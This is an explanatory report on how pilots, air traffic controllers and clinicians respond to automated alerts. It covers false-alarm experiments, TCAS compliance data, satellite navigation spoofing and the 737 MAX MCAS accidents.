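Independent evidence can change how likely an alert is to be true. Suppose the pilot looks out and sees the river on the wrong side of the aircraft, and this is 20 times as likely if the GPS is wrong as if it is right. The probability of a fault then rises from 9 to 66 per cent. If half of all alerts were true, it would rise from 50 to 95 per cent.

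### The cry-wolf effect

People who have had many false alerts respond to later ones slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after Shlomo Breznitz's work of 1984. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on the effect, in which 256 participants ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system caught 80 per cent of defective containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were defective, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the alarms were true.

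In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. They knew roughly how often alarms were true from practising with the system and then seeing its actual figures. They gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one. By the second half, participants for whom 10 per cent of alarms were true acted on about 16 per cent of them, while those for whom 70 or 90 per cent were true acted on almost all.

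Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten. Under this scoring, that was sensible. If 30 per cent of alarms are true, ignoring all of them gives the right decision 70 per cent of the time, and nobody can do better without further evidence. Participants in these groups also completed more chemical orders than those with mostly true alarms, because ignoring alarms saved them time. Manzey and colleagues point out that such a choice may be rational but unsafe, since a missed fault in a real plant can do far more harm than a false alarm.

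### Matching the odds

Another 16 of the 35 acted on some alarms and ignored others. This resembles probability matching, in which people respond to alerts about as often as the alerts are true. In Bliss, Gilson and Deaton's *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), about 90 per cent of participants matched in this way, and about 10 per cent responded to all the alarms or none.

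Matching leads operators to reject true alerts, even though it sounds reasonable. Suppose 70 of 100 alerts are true and an operator who cannot tell them apart accepts 70 per cent of them at random. The operator rejects 21 true alerts to reject nine false ones. If *p* is the share of alerts that are true, matching gives the right decision *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the time, which is 58 per cent here, while accepting every alert would give 70 per cent. Ellerby and Tunney describe matching in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* as an instinctive habit that appears in many kinds of repeated choice, even when it lowers people's rewards.

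Matching may be less common than Bliss and colleagues' figure suggests. In the chemical plant, average response rates to the less reliable alarms looked almost exactly like matching, but 35 of the 56 participants had either accepted at least nine alarms in ten or ignored at least nine in ten. If three operators accept every alert and seven accept none, the group accepts 30 per cent although nobody is matching. The participants who mixed their responses mostly accepted more alarms than matching would predict. When half the alarms were true, for example, they accepted 66 per cent. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these participants were reluctant simply to ignore an alarm and settled on a compromise.

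### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could inspect a container before deciding. An inspection took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals, but it always gave the right answer. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10 per cent of alarms were true, nobody ignored nine in ten alarms, and most people checked nearly every one.

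As a result, people made better decisions with the less reliable alarms. They judged 98 per cent of the alarms correctly when 10 per cent were true, but only 82 per cent when 70 per cent were true, because they then accepted many without checking. However, the checks reduced the number of orders they completed. Participants whose alarms were true half the time or less averaged about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

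Participants also treated the two possible mistakes differently, although each lost them two points. When 90 per cent of alarms were true, many people accepted them without checking, at a 10 per cent risk of reworking a good container. When 10 per cent were true, hardly anyone ignored them without checking, although the risk of letting a bad container through was also 10 per cent. Making each check take about 14 seconds changed little, and only three of 60 participants ignored more than 80 per cent of alarms. But when the researchers added another task, people began to ignore alarms again.

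In clear weather over a familiar river, an air-taxi pilot can check an alert with a glance. In cloud there may be nothing independent to check it against, and during a busy approach there may be no time. The pilot could reasonably treat the same alert differently in each case.

### Compliance and reliance

False alerts can also affect what operators do while the system is silent. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system: compliance, which is acting on an alert, and reliance, which is taking no precaution during silence, on the assumption that all is well. In principle, though, false alerts should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If a system never misses a fault, its operator has no reason to watch the sensors while it is silent, however many false alerts it gives.

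Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when its value left a safe range. These faults occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had a spoken alert that was always right. The other two groups had alert systems that were right in 60 per cent of trials. One system gave 32 false alerts and missed no faults, while the other missed 32 faults and gave no false alerts. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

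| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alerts | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts accepted | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alerts accepted | None given | 35% | None given |
| Average time to respond to a true alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses by the aid did not reduce compliance with its alerts, but false alerts did, mainly by slowing people down. Students whose aid gave false alerts still accepted 93 per cent of true alerts, but they took about four times as long as those with the perfect aid, and longer than the 0.91 seconds that students with no aid needed to notice a fault. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students read the gauge before agreeing. In an aircraft, this delay would keep a bad sensor in use for longer, even if the pilot eventually responded correctly.

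False alerts also reduced reliance. Students who received them followed the target less accurately than those with the perfect aid, even in trials with no fault and no alert, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. An earlier eye-tracking experiment, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), had suggested the same. Frequent false alerts led pilots to look more at the raw data and less at their other tasks, though the behavioural results were statistically too weak to be conclusive.

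People may notice false alerts more readily than misses and come to distrust the whole system. Another possible explanation is that alerts interrupt people, and the group with false alerts heard 72 of them while the group with misses heard eight. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Later evidence doesn't consistently show that false alerts do more harm than misses. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey in which misses had the stronger effect. Cutting the share of alarms that were true from 90 to 70 per cent reduced unchecked compliance by about a quarter, but cutting the share of silences that were correct from just 98 to 93 per cent reduced unchecked reliance as much.

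Schuler also combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. For every ten percentage points by which the share of true alerts rose, people accepted about seven points more of the alerts without checking. The equivalent figure for correct silences was about nine points, which was not significantly different statistically. People switched from mostly checking alerts to mostly accepting them when about 70 per cent were true. That figure is rough, because only three of the studies measured how often people checked alerts.

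### When is an alerting system worse than none?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to do more good than harm. They collected 35 comparisons between people working with and without an imperfect aid, and scored each by whether the aid significantly helped, significantly hurt or made no clear difference. A line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to help at 70 per cent reliability (95 per cent confidence interval, 63 to 77 per cent). Reliability here means the share of the aid's judgements, both alerts and silences, that are right.

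Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison, added three others and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their estimate of 65 per cent was similar but much less certain, with an interval from 39 to 72 per cent. Only two of their 12 studies showed any harm from an aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the published version of Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Without those two studies, there was no crossover point to estimate.

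A single reliability figure is also a poor guide when faults are rare. If one check in 1,000 involves a fault, the detector in the base-rate example is right in 99 per cent of checks, far above either estimate, but 91 per cent of its alerts are false. At the same fault rate, a device that never gave an alert would be right in 99.9 per cent of checks.

Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers of aircraft on course to pass too close together. Its reliability was above the whole interval when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that the software had correctly left alone, and below the interval when they counted none. They regarded the share of alerts that are true as a meaningful measure in practice, but found no reliable relationship between that share and the benefit people got from an aid. A designer therefore can't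 use the 70 per cent figure to judge whether an air taxi's sensor alerts are good enough.

### Good advice that people reject

People also reject advice they know is nearly always right, so low base rates cannot explain every override. Bartlett and McCarley asked volunteers to sort images of coloured dots into mostly blue and mostly orange, with and without an aid. The volunteers knew that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time, and learned after each image whether their own answer was correct. In three experiments, they were right about 84 or 85 per cent of the time without the aid and about 90 per cent with it.

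The aid therefore helped, but the volunteers would have been right 93 per cent of the time if they had always agreed with it. They must have rejected about three more correct judgements than wrong ones in every 100 images. In two of the experiments, the aid also rated the strength of its evidence. These ratings should have shown people when to overrule it, but those who saw them did no better than those who didn't. Offering points for correct answers in the third experiment didn't help much either, although the volunteers' shortfall against always following the aid then narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

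Participants' accuracy was close to what probability matching would produce, but their responses favoured the aid's judgements much less strongly than matching predicts, so they were probably using a different strategy. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a conference abstract on a very similar task, reports that people combined their judgement with a machine's less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

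People sometimes override correct alerts, but they may also keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75 per cent, even when they would do better to ignore it (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*). The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment accepted 35 per cent of false alerts even though they could read the gauge themselves.

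People would make both mistakes if they adjusted too little to the quality of the advice. Bartlett and McCarley cite several studies in which operators moved their second threshold in the right direction after a machine's judgement, but not as far as *β* requires. Such operators would accept too many alerts from a poor system and override too many from a good one. Schuler describes a 2023 study by Hutchinson and colleagues that fits this account. In that study, people underused an aid at first and adjusted only slowly as they gained experience with it.

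The evidence best supports the view that overriding is rational when alerts are mostly false and the operator cannot check them. Support for this view is much weaker when most alerts are true. The base rate would not justify an air-taxi pilot rejecting three in ten alerts from a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, unless the pilot had other evidence about the sensor or expected a needless switch to do about nine times as much harm as a missed one.

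Researchers cannot predict from these experiments how often operators override alerts in real systems. To collect enough data, they make faults far more common than in practice. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study encountered a fault in every other trial and learned within 30 seconds whether they had been right. A pilot might go months between true alerts about a sensor and might never find out whether a rejected alert was right.

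## How do operators respond to alerts in service?

Researchers running an experiment know which alerts are true because they planted the faults, but in service someone has to judge afterwards whether an alert was right and what the operator should have done. The result depends on how they define a correct response. Field records are still the best evidence of how people behave when alerts are rare and the danger is real.

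### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells pilots how to avoid a collision. Its most urgent alert is a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their commands so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

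Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths over southern Germany. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb within seconds of a Swiss air traffic controller telling them to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. The crew did not answer the controller, who repeated the instruction 14 seconds later. They then acknowledged it and descended.

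The 757's crew were also descending, following an instruction from their own TCAS. About half a minute later, the aircraft collided near Überlingen. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports that all 69 people on the Tupolev and both people on the 757 died.

The aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had obeyed their TCAS commands, or if the 757 had stayed at its height while the other crew followed the controller's instruction. They collided because the 757's crew followed TCAS while the other crew followed the controller, and neither had time to find out what the other was doing.

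The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule on which instruction took priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that German investigators found the regulations of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. A pilots' guide to TCAS called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a commercial blog's account of the accident. A crew could reasonably have taken that to mean the controller's instruction took priority.

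FlightGlobal reports that the investigators recommended that pilots follow a TCAS command whatever the controller says, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They also wanted aircraft to send the commands automatically to controllers, so that controllers could avoid contradicting them. According to MiGFlug, ICAO changed its rules in November 2003. Current guidance from the Swiss regulator FOCA, *Resolution advisories* (2025), requires pilots to follow the commands immediately, even against a controller's instruction.

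Under this rule, unlike the air taxi's, the pilot has no right to refuse the manoeuvre. The rule therefore gives TCAS the final authority, although in most aircraft the pilot must still move the controls to carry the manoeuvre out.

### How often pilots follow the command

Nearly two decades after Überlingen, many pilots still did not fly the commands correctly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used 12 months of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. The data predate the report's first edition in October 2020. The researchers examined 1,176 first commands that lasted at least eight seconds. They could not assess 144 that only told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds, because the radar messages did not include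 the limits.

A correct response was defined in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the command with the speed the command requires. Method B requires only the vertical speed a pilot could have reached by then, assuming five seconds to react and a steady change of vertical speed afterwards.

| Command | Correct after 8 seconds, Method A | Correct after 8 seconds, Method B |
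|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% of 148 | 30% of 148 |
| Descend | 25% of 122 | 34% of 122 |
| Level off | 43% of 759 | 65% of 624 |
| All assessed | 38% of 1,032 | 55% of 894 |

Method B's totals leave out 135 level-off commands, but the report's breakdown of all 759 also produces an overall rate of 55 per cent.

The methods differ most in how many responses they class as opposite, meaning that the pilot appeared to do the reverse of what TCAS instructed. Method A puts 34 per cent of responses in this category and Method B puts 1 per cent. For example, an aircraft may be climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS issues an instruction to level off. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and then slows the climb at the standard rate, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute eight seconds after the instruction. Method A can class this response as opposite because the aircraft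 is still climbing, while Method B counts it as correct.

Air Freight News' *Pilots mishandle mid-air crash warnings, European report finds* used the 38 per cent figure to report that almost two-thirds of pilots had responded incorrectly. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, now recommends Method B. Method B is the fairer measure because Method A can count a response as incorrect even when the pilot did everything the training requires.

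Under both methods, however, pilots responded poorly to climb and descend commands. Twelve seconds after the command, when pilots had had more time to reach the required speed, 21 per cent of responses to climb commands and 31 per cent of responses to descend commands were correct by either method. Many of the other pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly. By Method B, 41 per cent of responses to climb commands were weak in this way at eight seconds, and another 24 per cent showed no measurable change.

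Pilots in level flight responded least. Of the 22 told to climb, two followed the command correctly and 15 did nothing the radar could detect. Of the 16 told to descend, none followed the command correctly and nine did nothing the radar could detect.

A common explanation for pilots not following commands is that they can see the other aircraft and judge that they will miss it. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who said they had not followed 15 per cent of commands. Their main reason, given in 45 per cent of those cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. But sightings are unlikely to explain most of the failures. They should be harder at high altitude, where aircraft close on each other faster, yet above about 29,000 feet pilots flew only four of 28 climb commands correctly by Method A.

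The survey and the radar study also measure different things. A pilot who climbed too slowly would probably remember following the command, but would count as a failure in the radar study. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots responded as they did.

In close encounters with a descend command, the four aircraft whose pilots followed it correctly, as judged by Method A, passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 407 feet, compared with 60 feet for the two that did the opposite. A larger gap is expected when pilots obey, but six encounters are too few to measure the benefit.

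### Controllers who act before the alert

An alerting system warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may pass too close together. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect in the aircraft tracks around 495 of these alerts. They used the tracks to decide which alerts were true, and counted a change in an aircraft's path as a response. Forty-five per cent of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 per cent.

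Centres with more false alerts also had more unanswered alerts. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers in those centres responded more slowly. Their conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), reports much the same result for 497 alerts at five facilities, 47 per cent of them false. It also found that losses of separation (aircraft coming closer than the rules allow) were no more common where false alerts were more frequent.

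Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came. They were already watching the traffic, so they learned nothing new from many alerts, and they could check the rest against the radar picture. This fits the chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared once people could check an alarm. Controllers depended more on the alerting system when a conflict was hard to visualise.

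A comparison of five facilities cannot rule out a small effect, and any differences between them in traffic, staffing or training could have hidden the influence of false alerts. Even so, the study is good evidence that a false-alert rate near one in two does not necessarily make skilled operators ignore true alerts.

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated much higher rates of nuisance alerts in US en-route control: 62 per cent for conflict alerts and 91 per cent for warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could be counted as a nuisance.

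In a West African control centre, experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period and classified 313 as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024).

### Medication alerts

Prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. Poly and colleagues' 2020 review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 per cent, so a single typical rate would not be very informative.

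Alerts with similar override rates can differ widely in how often the overrides are appropriate. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts shown to outpatient prescribers in the United States between 2009 and 2011. Prescribers overrode 53 per cent of them, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. Prescribers overrode 77 per cent of allergy alerts and 78 per cent of alerts giving advice about patients with poor kidney function, but reviewers judged 92 per cent of the sampled allergy overrides appropriate and only 12 per cent of the kidney ones.

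A hospital that looked only at override rates would have seen no difference between the two kinds of alert. It might have switched both off or told prescribers to take both more seriously, and either policy would have been wrong for one kind.

### When the satellite position is false

Airline crews face much the same problem as the air-taxi pilot when interference affects satellite navigation. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European regulator EASA, divides this interference into jamming, which stops a receiver from picking up satellite signals, and spoofing, which makes it calculate a false position or time.

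Crews usually notice jamming quickly because the receiver stops working. Spoofing is harder to detect because the receiver keeps supplying a position that may look normal. No cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing.

On 25 November 2026, EASA listed 43 regions of airspace affected by interference in the previous seven days, from Warsaw and Helsinki to Delhi and Bangkok. According to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*, reports of jamming have risen by 67 per cent since 2023 and reports of spoofing by 193 per cent.

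These figures count reports and don't include the number of flights. EASA now lets airlines choose not to report jamming that had no effect on safety, though it still wants reports of every spoofing event. To track trends in jamming, it relies on the accuracy ratings that aircraft broadcast with their positions instead of on reports.

A false position spreads from the receiver to other systems that use its position and time. The table combines effects that EASA describes with the connections that IATA lists in its risk assessment.

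| System | What it takes from the receiver | Possible effect of a false signal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight management computer and map | Position | The aircraft's symbol moves, or the aircraft turns without a command from the crew |
| Inertial system combined with satellite data | Position | The combined position drifts away from the true one |
| Clock and text messages from controllers | Time | The time or date jumps, and the system discards messages |
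| Terrain warning | Position | A false "pull up" warning, or none when the ground is close |
| Position broadcasts | Position | Controllers and other aircraft receive a false position |

The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map to detect high ground ahead. If the position is false, it may warn of a mountain when the aircraft is over the sea. Even after the interference ends, some aircraft can't use satellite navigation for the rest of the flight, or show a wrong position later, during the approach.

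The map and the terrain warning share a source, so pilots cannot use one to check the other. On aircraft that blend satellite data into the inertial position, even the inertial system is not a fully independent check.

### Climbing away from mountains that aren't there

EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2024) reports that some crews obeyed false "pull up" terrain warnings and climbed steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. The warnings came during cruise as well as descent, approach and landing. Such a climb can take an aircraft through altitudes assigned to other aircraft, and TCAS may not warn the crew clearly in time because terrain warnings take priority over traffic alerts.

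According to ICAO (2026), a task force on interference identified these false climb alerts as the most severe threat in the cockpit. The task force worked with manufacturers to speed up software updates and training, so that pilots would not make dangerous climbs in busy airspace.

Safety specialists also worry about the opposite mistake, ignoring a true warning. An industry group that studied spoofing in 2024 called the weakened terrain warning its greatest safety concern. Its summary, published by ICAO, describes the number of false alerts as "astounding" and says that crews increasingly treat the risk as normal. Terrain warnings exist to stop crews from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and the group feared that decades of progress in preventing such accidents could be lost.

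Some crews also responded to interference by changing route or diverting to another airport. EASA does not say how many crews obeyed false terrain warnings and how many ignored them, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate comparable with the one for TCAS.

### What regulators and manufacturers advise

Deselecting the satellite receiver protects only part of the aircraft. Crew guidance from the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), the same industry group, gives priority to the manufacturer's and airline's procedures. It then advises pilots to remove GPS from the flight management computer so that the false position doesn't affect the aircraft's calculated position. The terrain warning and weather radar may still use GPS. Pilots therefore also need to switch off any mode that combines satellite and inertial data, and to set the clock to run by itself if the aircraft allows it.

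A single "agree" button like the air taxi's would hide this distinction. A pilot could correctly reject the GPS, see the map return to the right place and reasonably assume the problem was over, while the terrain warning kept using the rejected position.

EASA's 2026 bulletin tells airlines to train crews to follow the manufacturer's instructions for their aircraft, but it gives no general rule for deselecting the receiver or obeying a terrain warning. Crews should also check their position against ground-based radio beacons where possible, compare the satellite time with another clock and report anything unusual to controllers. Relying on the manufacturer's instructions makes sense because aircraft differ in which systems depend on the receiver, but it means a pilot who changes aircraft type may have to learn a different response to the same warning.

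The US regulator gives similar advice. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the regulator's March 2026 update lists time shifts, disagreements between positions and false terrain warnings among the signs of interference. The updated guide recommends checking against sources that don't use satellites and flying approaches guided by ground-based equipment. Beauchamp's notice to operators of Bombardier business jets, *FAA Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Interference Resource Guide*, points out that the guide's first version is generic, is not regulation and may not apply to a given aircraft.

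On some aircraft, crews can switch off the terrain system's look-ahead function. The Workgroup suggests doing this to prevent false alerts at cruising height, but only if the airline has an approved procedure. If the barometric altimeter reads 37,000 feet, the aircraft is about 8,000 feet above the summit of Everest. The altimeter measures air pressure and does not use satellites, so its reading is strong independent evidence that a terrain warning is false. On a cloudy approach among mountains, the crew cannot tell from the altimeter alone whether a warning is false.

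The two mistakes also differ greatly in how much harm they do. If hitting the ground were 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary climb, obeying would be the better choice even if only one warning in 500 were true. But in crowded airspace, an unnecessary climb could end in a collision, so pilots need an approved procedure rather than a calculation in the cockpit.

### What field records leave out

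Compliance figures can count a wrong response as correct when an alert is false. Michalski and Drozdowski compared each pilot's manoeuvre with the TCAS command, which is reasonable because the rule requires pilots to obey. A similar study of terrain warnings would count a crew as correct if it climbed steeply in response to a false warning, and as having failed if it checked the altimeter, recognised the warning as false and stayed at its assigned height.

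Radar and software logs also record what operators did but not what they knew. A pilot who didn't follow a command to climb may have had the other aircraft in sight, misheard the command or been looking elsewhere, and the radar track would be the same in each case. The joystick movements in the robot study by Dehais and colleagues have the same limitation.

The outcome also doesn't show whether an override was right. Most aircraft still miss each other when a pilot ignores a collision-avoidance command, and most patients who receive a questionable prescription come to no harm. Reviewers have to judge the decision from the evidence available at the time, as Nanji's did with medical records. For a disputed sensor, that evidence may be missing. If an air-taxi pilot rejects an alert about the GPS, the aircraft's log will hold the three positions and the pilot's answer. Without an outside record,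 such as a radar track, investigators may not be able to tell which position was correct any better than the pilot could.

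## What have accidents with faulty sensors shown?

An aircraft's log may not show which sensor was right, but accident investigators often have more evidence. They can examine the wreckage, compare several recorders and test the failed part. They can also determine which people or systems had the authority to act on a false reading. The four cases described here differ in how that authority was arranged, and the last did not involve a sensor failure.

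### Software that acted without asking: the 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in each, a single false angle-of-attack reading led software to push the nose down repeatedly.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS makes it feel heavier by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tends to drop. MCAS works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up.

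On the Lion Air aircraft, the false reading reached the stabiliser in five steps:

1. Engineers had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor the day before. A repair shop had calibrated the replacement wrongly, and it read about 21 degrees too high.
2. The sensor's electrical circuit worked, so the unit that processes air data passed the reading on as valid.
3. One of two flight control computers was in charge of MCAS, and it used only the sensor on its own side. The computers took turns from flight to flight, starting with the left one after the aircraft was powered up. This was the first flight of the day, so the left computer was in charge.
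4. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS compared the false reading with its threshold and began moving the stabiliser. At low speed it could move it by 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
5. The captain pressed the trim switches on the control wheel to bring the nose back up. This interrupted MCAS but also reset it. Five seconds after he released the switches, MCAS acted again because the reading was still high.

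Two full activations without correction were enough to drive the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

### What the Lion Air crew saw

The crew received many alerts, but none identified the faulty sensor. As the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of an approaching stall. Messages then showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The faulty angle-of-attack sensor caused these disagreements too, because the air-data system uses angle of attack to correct its pressure measurements. An "AOA DISAGREE" message should also have appeared, but on the MAX it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

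The pilots could counter MCAS by pressing the trim switches until the aircraft was back in balance, setting two cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor, or extending the flaps. Pulling back on the column stops automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it didn't stop MCAS because Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was active.

The crew extended the flaps after the first activation, and MCAS stopped. They later retracted the flaps, and MCAS activated 21 times over about the next five minutes. The captain countered it with the trim switches while the first officer searched for and read the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The flight recorder's trim readings from then on start at 5.4 units, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

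| Seconds before the recording ended | Automatic nose-down trim | Setting reached | First officer's nose-up trim in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds, in two presses |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds |

The first officer pulled hard on the column throughout, eventually with 103 pounds of force. The regulations allow no more than 75 pounds, even briefly. He was using the control that felt natural, but each short press of the trim switches allowed MCAS to activate again.

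### The assumption about the pilot

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would notice an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and begin to correct it within about three seconds, then trim away the remaining force on the column. This assumption was much like the pilot's contract in the air-taxi proof. Because of it, Boeing rated a false activation as a "major" hazard, which did not require detailed analysis of its possible causes. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not face the shaking column and the other alerts at the same time.

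The Lion Air captain reacted quickly, though not in the way the analysis assumed. He pulled back on the column within two seconds of MCAS's first activation, but didn't use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the previous evening. They used the cutout switches only after three minutes and 40 seconds, during which MCAS activated 12 times. They then flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. When the FAA (2020) allowed the MAX to fly again, it wrote that it had concluded from this flight that an average crew without prior knowledge could deal with the failure using existing procedures. The flight was weak evidence for that, because the captain had discussed the new sensor with an engineer before take-off and had help from another pilot travelling as a passenger.

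After the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure that relied on the cutout switches. Four months later, the procedure did not prevent the crash of Flight 302. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the left angle-of-attack reading became false about ten seconds after the pilots raised the nose for take-off. The captain's control column shook, his displayed airspeed dropped from 170 to 156 knots, and a bar on his display indicated that he should point the nose 10 degrees below the horizon.

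According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew used the cutout switches, which were the right override. But by then the aircraft was flying very fast, which makes the manual trim wheel hard to turn, and they could not move the stabiliser with it. They appear to have switched the electric motor back on. After two brief presses of the trim switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crew could not recover.

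AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the final Ethiopian report, which gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack input. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports that American and French investigators agreed that the design of MCAS was a major cause. But they thought the Ethiopians had said too little about the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at take-off power, which let the speed build up. The Americans also thought a bird had probably broken the sensor's vane, while the Ethiopians blamed an electrical fault. Neither disagreement affects the point about authority, because MCAS could act on one sensor and so was exposed to both kinds of failure.

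### How Boeing redesigned MCAS

The FAA required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Boeing made five main changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS used one | MCAS compares two, and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| Repeated activation | Possible each time the pilot used the trim switches | Once per high reading, until the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold |
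| Total movement | Each activation added to the last | MCAS stops while the pilot can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone |
| Computers | One computer's trim commands went unchecked | Two computers compare commands, and a working one can block a faulty one |
| "AOA DISAGREE" message | Only with the optional gauge | On every aircraft |

The 5.5-degree limit allows for normal differences between vanes on opposite sides of the fuselage. If the vanes differ by less than that, the computer takes the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. The result can therefore rise only when both vanes read higher than the previous result, and it rises only to the lower of the two readings. If the true angle stays at 4 degrees while one vane drifts up to 8, the result stays at 4.

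Because there are only two sensors, the redesigned software turns the function off when they disagree, rather than choosing between them. A light marked "SPEED TRIM FAIL" then comes on, but the crew do not need to do anything. The light can come on without the "AOA DISAGREE" message, because the message requires a larger difference between the sensors, 10 degrees.

MCAS can still depend on a single sensor. If the air-data unit detects a broken circuit in one sensor, MCAS keeps using the other. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one did occur, MCAS could make only one movement of up to 2.5 degrees.

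European regulators also wanted a third source of angle of attack and a way to silence a false stall warning. Boeing's third source is a value calculated from other sensors, which could show which vane is wrong. Europe and Canada already let crews pull a circuit breaker to stop the control column from shaking when the stall warning is false, but the FAA did not adopt that procedure.

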